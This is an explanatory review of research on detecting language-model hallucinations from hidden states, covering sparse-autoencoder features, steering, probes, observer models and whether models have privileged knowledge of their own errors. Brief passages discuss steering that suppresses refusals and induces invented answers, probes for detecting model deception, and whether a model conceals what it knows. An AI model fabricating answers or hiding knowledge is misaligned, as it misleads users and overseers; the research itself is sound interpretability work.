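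The best features were active almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities, and in the smaller Gemma model they appeared around layer 9. The unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity feature was active on the correct versions of these names. The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity features were active on these songs more often and the known-entity features less often.

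Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a linear probe on the hidden state. The difference was not statistically significant. It is impressive that a single number from a network trained without labels comes close to a probe that uses thousands of numbers.

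Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that directly predicts wrong answers. They used the chat model Gemma 2B, excluded questions it declined to answer, and read its features just before the answer began. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732, similar to that of other closed-book probes that read the hidden state before the answer. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and on announcements that a detail is still to come, so it seems to represent missing information in general, including information that other people lack.

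### Steering refusals and inventions

Adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state, x ← x + αd, is equivalent to raising the feature's activation. Ferrando and colleagues did this in chat models, which sometimes decline to answer questions about people or films they don't recognise.

Raising the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse to give LeBron James's birthplace. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player, but with the feature raised, it called him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

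The researchers also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model by changing every weight matrix W that writes to the hidden state:

W ← W − Wdᵀd

This change prevented every layer from writing along d, and refusals fell sharply. The model had got every tested fact about these entities wrong, so most of the answers that replaced refusals were probably fabricated.

The removal is better evidence than the steering, because the steering was very strong. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so if the two are at right angles, the result has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original. Such a large change shows what the direction can do, but not how much it matters at its usual strength. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

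The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which has no training in refusing questions. These features still affect refusals in the chat model, which suggests that chat training used a recognition signal that already existed. The signal also affects recall. Certain attention heads move facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known.

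This makes the features hard to use as a remedy, because steering pushes the model the same way on every question. A remedy would have to make the model refuse when it doesn't know the answer and reply when it does. Vicentino concluded that steering several features at once can look successful when it only induces hallucination. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, reports more encouraging results. Directions tied to invented facts about unknown entities changed the model's behaviour with little disruption.

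Steering can sometimes restore a correct answer if the model still stores the fact. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on question sets in which 0 to 100 per cent of the answers were new to the model. More new facts and longer training led to more wrong answers on other questions. The researchers then looked for features whose activation rose or fell steadily as the share of new facts increased.

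In the models trained longest on only new facts, adjusting just one of these features restored part of the lost accuracy. A model fine-tuned on familiar facts also got between 72 and 87 per cent of the recovered answers right, so the training had apparently blocked access to facts without erasing them. But because the experimenters caused this damage themselves and kept only features that improved accuracy on a set of development questions, the result doesn't show that the same features cause errors in ordinary models.

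### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model may recognise a film and know its director but not its release date. In the sentences that Ferrando and colleagues used to find their features, the name comes before the words that specify the fact. These models process text from left to right, so their activations at the last token of "12 Angry Men" can't depend on whether the rest of the sentence calls for the director or the year. A feature at that position can reflect how much the model has stored about the film, but not whether it has stored the fact the sentence calls for.

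The labels obscure the difference between recognizing an entity and knowing facts about it. A player counts as known if the model gets his team and birthplace right, even if it gets his birth date wrong. The researchers also discarded many of the entities about which the model knows little, which removed cases where the model is most likely to recognize a name without knowing much about it. That is reasonable for finding a recognition feature, but it makes the feature look more useful for predicting errors than it is.

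*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how recognition can lead to fabrication in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 30 million features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks. The researchers traced which features activate or suppress one another on a given prompt, then changed some of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself to check the result.

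Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asks it in a conversation which sport he plays, it apologises and replies that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any conversation. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-entity and known-answer features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model answer.

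Experiments that changed these features supported this account. When the researchers raised the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "basketball".

The same mechanism explains a fabrication Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name activated several known-entity and known-answer features, which partly suppressed the "can't answer" group even though Haiku did not know the answer. Once Haiku had begun to answer, a well-known paper in his field was a plausible guess. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer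 features, Haiku eventually refused.

On this account, the error arises because the recognition signal is active even though recognizing the name is not enough to answer the question. A detector that relied on this signal would tend to classify the Karpathy answer as correct, just as probes of the prompt struggle with the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied. However, the known-answer features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. Their strength might therefore help distinguish partial from full knowledge, though two names are too few to tell.

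The evidence comes from a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose successful cases to present. They also had to change features far beyond their normal activations to get interesting effects. Raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, whereas the corresponding change in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse even questions about LeBron James. The account probably captures part of the mechanism and leaves other parts unexplained.

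### Detectors built from features

RAGLens, the detector in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, checks answers against retrieved documents. It takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the response, z̄ⱼ, and keeps the features that are most informative about the hallucination label. It then adds up a separate curve for each feature:

log-odds of hallucination = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(z̄ⱼ)

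A curve can rise, fall or level off, so the detector is more flexible than a linear probe. A user can still see how much each feature contributes to a warning. The table gives AUROC for responses from two Llama-2 models on RAGTruth and Dolly, another set of responses with human labels.

| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | Dolly, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
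| ReDeEP | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

RAGLens loses most of this advantage when compared with a better probe on ordinary hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues' linear probe, described earlier, scored 0.916 on the Llama-2-13B responses in RAGTruth, slightly above RAGLens, though it used a different model's hidden states. RAGLens may also benefit from the link between length and hallucination in RAGTruth, because a longer response gives a feature more chances to reach a high value.

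One of the paper's comparisons suggests that RAGLens doesn't need sparsity to work. For Llama-3.2-1B, the detector did better when it used the encoder's values from before the activation function set most of them to zero. F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on RAGTruth and from 0.56 to 0.69 on TofuEval, a set of summaries of meetings and interviews. Before that step, each value is a linear function of the hidden state. The autoencoder may supply useful directions, but discarding the weak values loses information about hallucination.

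Dubanowska and colleagues found that a detector could score 0.71 on RAGTruth by recognising the task. They also tested autoencoder features within each task. Their feature classifier scored 0.71 on question answering, 0.64 on data descriptions and 0.62 on summaries, while linear probes on hidden states scored 0.69, 0.66 and 0.64. Neither the feature classifier nor the linear probe did better than guessing when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD.

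RAGLens does better within tasks, scoring 0.82 to 0.88 with Llama-2-7B as the reading model, so recognising the task can't explain its results. Transfer between tasks is uneven. A version trained on summaries scored 0.83 on question answering, but one trained on data descriptions scored only 0.54 on summaries.

The features make the detector's warnings easier to understand. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B is active on unsupported numbers and times, such as an age that the source never mentions, and another is active on prominent words that the source supports. The researchers also gave Llama-2-7B the warnings and asked it to revise 450 of its responses, and human judges checked 45 of these. The judges found hallucinations in 32 of the originals, in 28 after a general warning, and in 25 after a warning that pointed to particular words. The sample is small, but the results suggest that pointing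 to particular words helps.

For factual answers, Chen, Fan and colleagues selected features that push the model towards a wrong answer and away from the right one. Their score for a feature with activation sᵢ and direction dᵢ is

Cᵢ = sᵢ dᵢ·(u_wrong − u_correct)

where u_wrong and u_correct are the vectors the model uses to score the two answers as its next token. A probe on the 100 highest-scoring features had an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, the benchmark used for training, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. HaloScope, a detector that reads hidden states, scored 0.84 and 0.79. The large advantage on the training benchmark therefore almost disappeared on new data.

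Some of these features may represent particular wrong answers rather than hallucination in general. One was highly active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993. The selection rule favours any feature that promotes the wrong token, so this could be a feature for 1993 that would also be active when 1993 is correct. Chen, Fan and colleagues describe their features as causal, but the score measures only a direct path to the output. Changing the features and checking whether the errors disappear would be a stronger test.

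*Ghost Tracks*, a 2026 workshop paper, follows how features compete across layers. In correct answers, one feature tends to become dominant, while in hallucinations several remain active and none dominates. *From Noise to Narrative* describes a related pattern, in which a model uses more concepts as experimenters make its input more uncertain. A detector based on the competition between features had an AUROC of 0.903 on the small model Phi-2, but only 0.722 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.650 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It would probably also miss errors such as saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where a strong association makes the wrong answer dominant.

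### Feature probes against plain probes

Most of these studies test features on one or two datasets, where a lucky choice of features or a weak baseline can decide the result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) made a much broader comparison across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a headline made the front page and whether the answer to a science question is correct. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B's hidden states at the last token of each text.

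To build the feature probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the hidden states. To simulate choosing a method without seeing the test answers, they selected the one with the best validation score on each task, first from the standard classifiers alone and then with the feature probes included. If feature probes are useful, including them should raise the average test score.

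With plenty of balanced data, the feature probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Feature probes gave no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than a plain linear probe when some of the training labels were randomly flipped. Readable features might have been expected to help most in these three conditions.

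Plain probes also transferred better to changed data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase. A feature can therefore be narrower than a readable label such as "mentions of living rooms" implies.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for feature probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that its baseline was too weak. Both probes in the earlier study used the highest value over all the tokens in a text, which suits features but works poorly on the separate entries of a hidden state. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added a stronger baseline, attention pooling, and ran the comparison on a sample of their tasks.

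| Feature probe | Competing probes on hidden states | Tasks on which the feature probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or attention pooling | 8.7% |

Feature probes looked much better when they used all the tokens, but more than half of that improvement disappeared when the baseline probe could use them too. That baseline used attention pooling, as did the probe from CH-Wang and colleagues. RAGLens also takes the highest activation over all tokens, so its advantage over Azaria and Mitchell's single-token probe may partly come from using more tokens.

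Other comparisons had similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes beat autoencoder features at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and they gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that hidden states were slightly better overall than autoencoder features for detecting deception, although the features helped some probes when the lies involved pressure to cause harm.

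Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that current versions are imperfect and that better ones may close the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides evidence that current versions are imperfect. On artificial data whose true features are known, linear probes on the activations recovered those features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. There is less evidence that better versions would close the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published over about 14 months and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement.

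Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that feature probes outperform competing methods on safety-related data if they use the whole dictionary across many tokens and treat each feature as on or off, though the competing methods used only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried treating features as on or off and found no significant benefit.

A better defence is that autoencoders are meant mainly for interpretation rather than accuracy. A plain probe gives one direction, while a feature probe divides its evidence into parts that a person can inspect separately. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature that separated the two classes well responded mostly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended with one, and the human texts often ended with a space. Inspecting features could expose similar shortcuts in hallucination data. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the same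 shortcut with a plain probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and checking where it scored highest.

Features may have an advantage over plain probes when human labels are systematically wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from a grammar dataset, and the vote differed from a quarter of the human labels. On these disputed sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a plain probe trained on the human labels did. The feature's overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. Human labels in hallucination datasets also contain systematic errors, which features learned without those labels could help researchers find.

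## Whether the signal is the model's own knowledge

A probe may detect a model's fabrications only because the model has read the text. A model processes all the text so far to choose each new token, so its hidden states reflect that text whether or not the model wrote it. If a second model, an observer, reads the same text, its hidden states will reflect the text too. If a probe on the observer detects the fabrications equally well, the success of a probe on the model that wrote the text is no evidence that this model has special knowledge of its own errors.

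Forced decoding shows where such special knowledge would have to come from. As CH-Wang and colleagues note, the prompt and the response are enough to reconstruct the hidden states of a model whose weights are available:

hidden states = H(prompt, response, weights)

A model's hidden states depend only on the text and the model's weights. If the writer's hidden states reveal something that those of an observer model reading the same text do not, the difference must come from the weights, and so from what the two models have learned. CH-Wang and colleagues expected hidden states to provide clues that a classifier reading only the text could not get "directly and efficiently". That is reasonable, but it concerns how easily a probe can extract the clues, which the observer's hidden states might also contain.

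### Observers reading the same text

CH-Wang and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B's responses through two other models in the same family, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and trained probes on those models' hidden states. They found no statistically significant difference between the three models in how well the probes detected hallucinations, though some of the test sets were small, so the models may still differ. Because the probes also worked on models that hadn't written the text, the result weakens the case for reading the paper's "Yes, they do" as a claim about self-knowledge.

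Rathmayr and colleagues used only observers and did not train a probe on any writer's own hidden states. Their strong results show that observers can detect hallucinations well, but not whether a probe on the writer would do better.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared classifiers that used a model's own hidden states with classifiers that used another model's. The classifiers were trained to find the first token of each hallucinated span, and the main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. On answers written by SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the area was 0.471 with the hidden states of Gemma 2 (2 billion) and 0.362 with SmolLM2's own. Gemma 2 is the more capable model, though, so its advantage may come from representing text better in general.

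To rule this out, Gupta and Buscaldi reversed the roles and had SmolLM2 read answers that the much larger Mistral-7B had written for RAGTruth. They tried five classifiers, three of which included a component that penalises impossible label sequences, such as a hallucination that continues without having begun.

| Classifier | Mistral-7B's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
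| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with sequence penalty | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and sequence penalty | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with sequence penalty | 0.043 | 0.079 |

Random guessing would score 0.005. The small observer did better with three classifiers and worse with two. Gupta and Buscaldi present the result as preliminary because the test data contained only 57 onsets and they trained each classifier once. Their choice of layers adds uncertainty. Replacing the selected layers of SmolLM2 with a random set raised the simplest classifier's score on SmolLM2's own text from 0.330 to 0.380, a larger change than the 0.021 difference between the best scores in the two columns. The evidence supports a rough tie more than the advantage for observers that the title suggests.

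### What would count as privileged access

A tie on source-based text is what one would expect whether or not the writer has self-knowledge. The reason is that the label depends on different things in different tasks. If y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, then

grounded generation: y = g(source, response)

closed-book, after the answer: y = t(question, answer)

closed-book, before the answer: y = c(question, weights of the answering model)

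In grounded generation, the label depends only on the source and the response, so a careful observer who sees both can find the errors without knowing anything about the model. This removes one argument that the model has private knowledge of its errors, but it doesn't show that the model's internal states contain no signal. A student can know that a quotation in an essay is wrong even if a teacher with the same book can also find the mistake.

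In grounded generation, a model might still have privileged access before it writes the unsupported words, because its weights affect whether it is about to depart from the source. Rathmayr and colleagues tried to predict hallucination from the observer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and got an AUROC of only 0.52. But RAGTruth pairs each prompt with responses from all six models, so one hidden state had to predict six labels that could differ. A fair test would compare the writer's hidden state with an observer's at the end of the prompt, using one writer's responses at a time.

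The label on a closed-book answer depends on the facts, so detecting errors depends on whether the model reading the answer has learned them. The cross-model tests in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* support this. On text generated by other models, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the probed model's own text. Probes on larger models performed better, and all the probes performed better on text generated by smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models generate true statements that smaller models can't verify. These patterns are consistent with probes that draw more on a model's knowledge of the world than on its knowledge of itself. However, training also added small sets of adjustable weights to the models, so the probes may partly reflect new abilities and not just information the models already represented.

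Before a model gives a closed-book answer, the label depends on whether the model's own weights let it recall the fact. Seo and colleagues argue that this is the right time to look for self-awareness, since detection after the answer may become a test of reading comprehension. It is therefore also the best time to run the test for privileged access described earlier, which compares a probe on the answering model's states with one on the states of another, comparably capable model.

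### Tests on questions the model has yet to answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of this test at Anthropic. They fine-tuned models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, they used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, and looked at TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly.

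| Questions | Mean P(IK), model A | Mean P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone got right. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, both models' averages would move in the same direction. But each model could have learned from its training labels which topics it was strong on, and an outsider could learn this from the same labels.

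Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model to predict the other's successes. After training, B predicted its own successes slightly better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.863.

Ashuach and colleagues made a broader comparison using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and later Qwen-3-32B. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each question. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states usually did no better than probes on another model's. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the maths problems, which could hide any information found only in a model's own states.

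They then tested the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the answering model's own states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers.

| Answering model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement | MATH, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
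| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On questions where the models disagreed, all eight differences on two factual datasets were statistically significant, but only one of the four on Mintaka, a third factual dataset, was. Gemma also had an advantage on the full factual sets, but its hidden states were generally the best at predicting the other models' success too, so it may just represent questions better.

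The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onwards. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the private information concerns recall from memory, which builds up through the layers. They found no consistent advantage on maths problems at any depth. They suggest that a maths problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any capable model can detect.

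The results are good evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to the model, but not much. Judging from the published figures, even probes on a model's own states scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these factual questions, where guessing scores 0.5. Correctness is hard to predict on such questions because a model that disagrees with other models is often near the limit of what it can recall.

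An advantage in both directions also doesn't prove that both models have private information. Suppose A's states show whether A can recall a fact, while B's show only how hard the question is. A's states will then predict A's success better than B's states do. B's states will also appear to predict B's success better on questions that only one of the models answers correctly. This is because a probe trained on A's states to predict B's success learns to treat A's recall as a sign that B will succeed, which is usually right but always wrong on these questions. It would help to report whether each model's own probe beats guessing on these questions, as well as whether it beats the probe trained on the other model's states.

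The comparison also depends on which outside model is used. Seo and colleagues used a small text encoder. Another large language model would also have learned which people and places are obscure, so part of the lead that Llama's hidden states had over the encoder may come from general knowledge. The lead does not always grow on new domains, and it fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain, a dataset that requires longer answers.

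Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no clear self-knowledge even in much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Without seeing the answer, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. But Llama answers about 78 per cent of these questions correctly, so a model that had learned nothing useful could score about the same by always predicting success. This comparison is therefore weak evidence against privileged access.

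When Xiao and colleagues also showed the models the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. They attribute this advantage to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, and Qwen also does better on the exam itself. Similarly, probes on larger models were better at checking long-form text, whichever model wrote it.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Researchers can also prompt a model to judge its own answers, without using a probe. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and measured the probability it assigned to the answer being true. This self-assessment improved with model size, and improved further when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

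However, they point out that in this set-up a model can't distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied. It is therefore checking its own text as an observer, and another model could do the same check. More generally, studies disagree about whether models recognise their own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies that found recognition above chance and a third study, of ten models, that found they rarely beat chance.

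P(IK) reflects whether the answer is available to the model, either from memory or from text in the prompt, even though Kadavath and colleagues trained it on questions without sources. When they asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when they added a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame to the prompt.

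Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried to detect invented references by questioning the models that produced them. They asked each of six models for 1,000 titles of works on computer science and labelled a title as hallucinated if a web search for the exact words found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 per cent of its titles. In new sessions, they asked the model either whether the work existed or who wrote it. They asked the second question, which doesn't require the model to assess itself, three times and checked whether the answers agreed, assuming that a model would invent different authors for a work it had never encountered.

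Asking GPT-4 directly gave an AUROC of 0.887, and checking the authors gave 0.878. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating references. They also infer that part of the problem comes from how models generate text, since the same model can often reject a title it has just invented.

But they tested each model only on its own titles. GPT-4 might spot ChatGPT's invented titles just as well, in which case the experiment measured its familiarity with the literature. The method also fails when a fabrication resembles something real. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same authors all three times, because those authors wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. This error is similar to the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied, in which a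 strong association makes a wrong answer look like recall.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Sometimes a probe identifies the right answer while the model gives the wrong one. This may not mean that the model knows the truth and conceals it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined that interpretation in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model asked whether the musician Sting was a police officer gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, but a probe on its hidden states favoured "no".

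They sorted such disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. They used "deception" for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, without implying any intention, "confabulation" for cases where the model is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure, and "heterogeneity" for disagreements arising because the model's answers and the probe are each better on different questions. Only one dataset, CREAK, had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and it also had many cases where the probe was wrong. In the other datasets, most disagreements involved uncertainty in the model, the probe, or both.

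The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J. The last column combines the model's probabilities with the probe's.

| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Combining the probe with the model's output probabilities improved results on SciQ, which shows that those probabilities contained useful information the probe had missed. The probe was also better calibrated, meaning its confidence was closer to the share of its answers that were right. A model that assigns too high a probability to a doubtful answer can disagree with a well-calibrated probe even if neither contains reliable information about the fact.

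The probe also has the advantage of training on many labelled answers, while the model receives only a prompt. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its own answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. The original models' answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts would probably have changed the pattern of disagreements.

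The probe that chose among 30 sampled answers in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* had the same advantage. Fine-tuning the model on the probe's training labels would show how far training can close the gap between the model and the probe. Probing the hidden states of a second model as it reads the same 30 answers would show whether the signal is found only in the model that wrote them.

Rathmayr and colleagues found an even larger gap in models that had written none of the text. They asked each of four models whether any part of a response was unsupported and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The AUROC was between 0.661 and 0.728 for the Qwen models and 0.418 for Llama, which is worse than guessing. Probes on the same models scored 0.879 to 0.894. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the researchers tried only one prompt,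 without examples. Still, the results show that a model's hidden states can support much better judgements than the model gives when asked, even about another model's text. Such a gap is therefore not evidence that a model is concealing errors in its own writing.

### Stated confidence and introspection

Xiao and colleagues also asked models to state, as a percentage, how likely an answer was to be correct. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence in its own MMLU answers had an AUROC of 0.805, while Qwen3-32B's confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.833. For Gemma3-27B's answers, the AUROC was 0.738 using its own confidence and 0.725 using Qwen3-32B's. Neither model was clearly better than Qwen3-32B at judging its own answers.

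Training on other models' graded answers helped more. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, and it scored 0.890 on Llama's answers and 0.865 on Gemma's. When they trained it only on answers from the model it had to judge, it scored 0.857 and 0.811. The additional examples probably taught it more about which questions and answers tend to go wrong across models. Its confidence was also far better calibrated, differing from actual accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, compared with 16 points for the confidence Llama and Gemma stated in their own answers.

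Research on introspection has made similar comparisons for other kinds of self-knowledge, with mixed results. Ashuach and colleagues cite a study by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but the advantage was mostly limited to simple tasks. They also cite work by Li and colleagues in which models explained their own internal computations better than outside models did.

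*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage when models predict how a different prompt would change their behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on examples of their own behaviour and of each other's. Training made the predictions much better, even on prompts from a different source, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The models had evidently learned facts about behaviour from the examples, which does not require access to internal states.

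*Strangers to Themselves* finds that what models say about their own behaviour is largely generic compared with an outsider's predictions, and that more capable models do no better. In Anthropic's research on whether models can report on their own activations, more capable models did do better. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's researchers altered activations directly, which put information inside the model that an observer could not have recovered from the text. By contrast, anyone who studies the output can observe a model's usual behaviour, such as an unsupported claim in a summary.

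## What the results imply for detecting fabrications

A detector can be useful even if it picks up nothing that deserves to be called self-knowledge. Its practical value depends on how many fabrications it catches, how many false alarms it raises and how much computation it needs. Probes need little because the model has already computed the hidden states they read, whereas the alternatives involve sampling several answers and comparing them, asking a model to judge the answer, or searching for evidence.

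### Predicting disagreement from a single answer

A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. Semantic entropy measures this by sampling about ten answers and grouping those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, then

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

If nine of ten answers agree, the entropy H is 0.33. If the ten are spread evenly over five meanings, H is 1.61. The drawback is that the model has to answer each question several times.

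Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict from the hidden state of a single answer whether semantic entropy is high or low. The labels come from the model's own samples, so training needs no answer key. On the datasets used for training, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new datasets, they outperformed the correctness probes by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and answer length. Measuring semantic entropy directly, by sampling ten answers, still worked better than either kind of probe.

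To check that the probe tracked uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had contained no such passages. On BioASQ, however, a probe could predict low entropy just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which are common in that dataset and allow few different answers.

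A probe trained this way learns from its target to count an answer as safe if the model always repeats it, so it will tend to miss the associated hallucinations described earlier.

### Labelling long answers with web search

Most of these tests used short answers with a single fact to check. A long answer may contain dozens of names, dates and citations, some real and some invented, and a warning about the whole answer doesn't help the reader much. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for individual details. The paper covers closed-book answering, so a hallucination is a detail that the facts don't support.

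The researchers wrote more than 20,000 prompts about research topics, famous people, court cases and scientific literature, and asked the models to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. An entity had to be right in its context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counted as an error.

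The labels are noisy. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6 per cent of the errors but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities it examined. If those rates held for ordinary answers in which one entity in five is false, about 44 per cent of the entities labelled as hallucinated would be correct. A probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict what Claude fails to confirm, and a perfect detector would score badly against them.

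### Training a detector that works during generation

The simplest version of the detector is a linear probe that gives every token a score as the model writes it. The training has to deal with the fact that an error may occupy only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and penalising the probe for low scores on "born in" would be a mistake. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

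loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. The first sum runs over tokens i and gives ten times as much weight to tokens inside entities. The second runs over entities s and uses only the highest score in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

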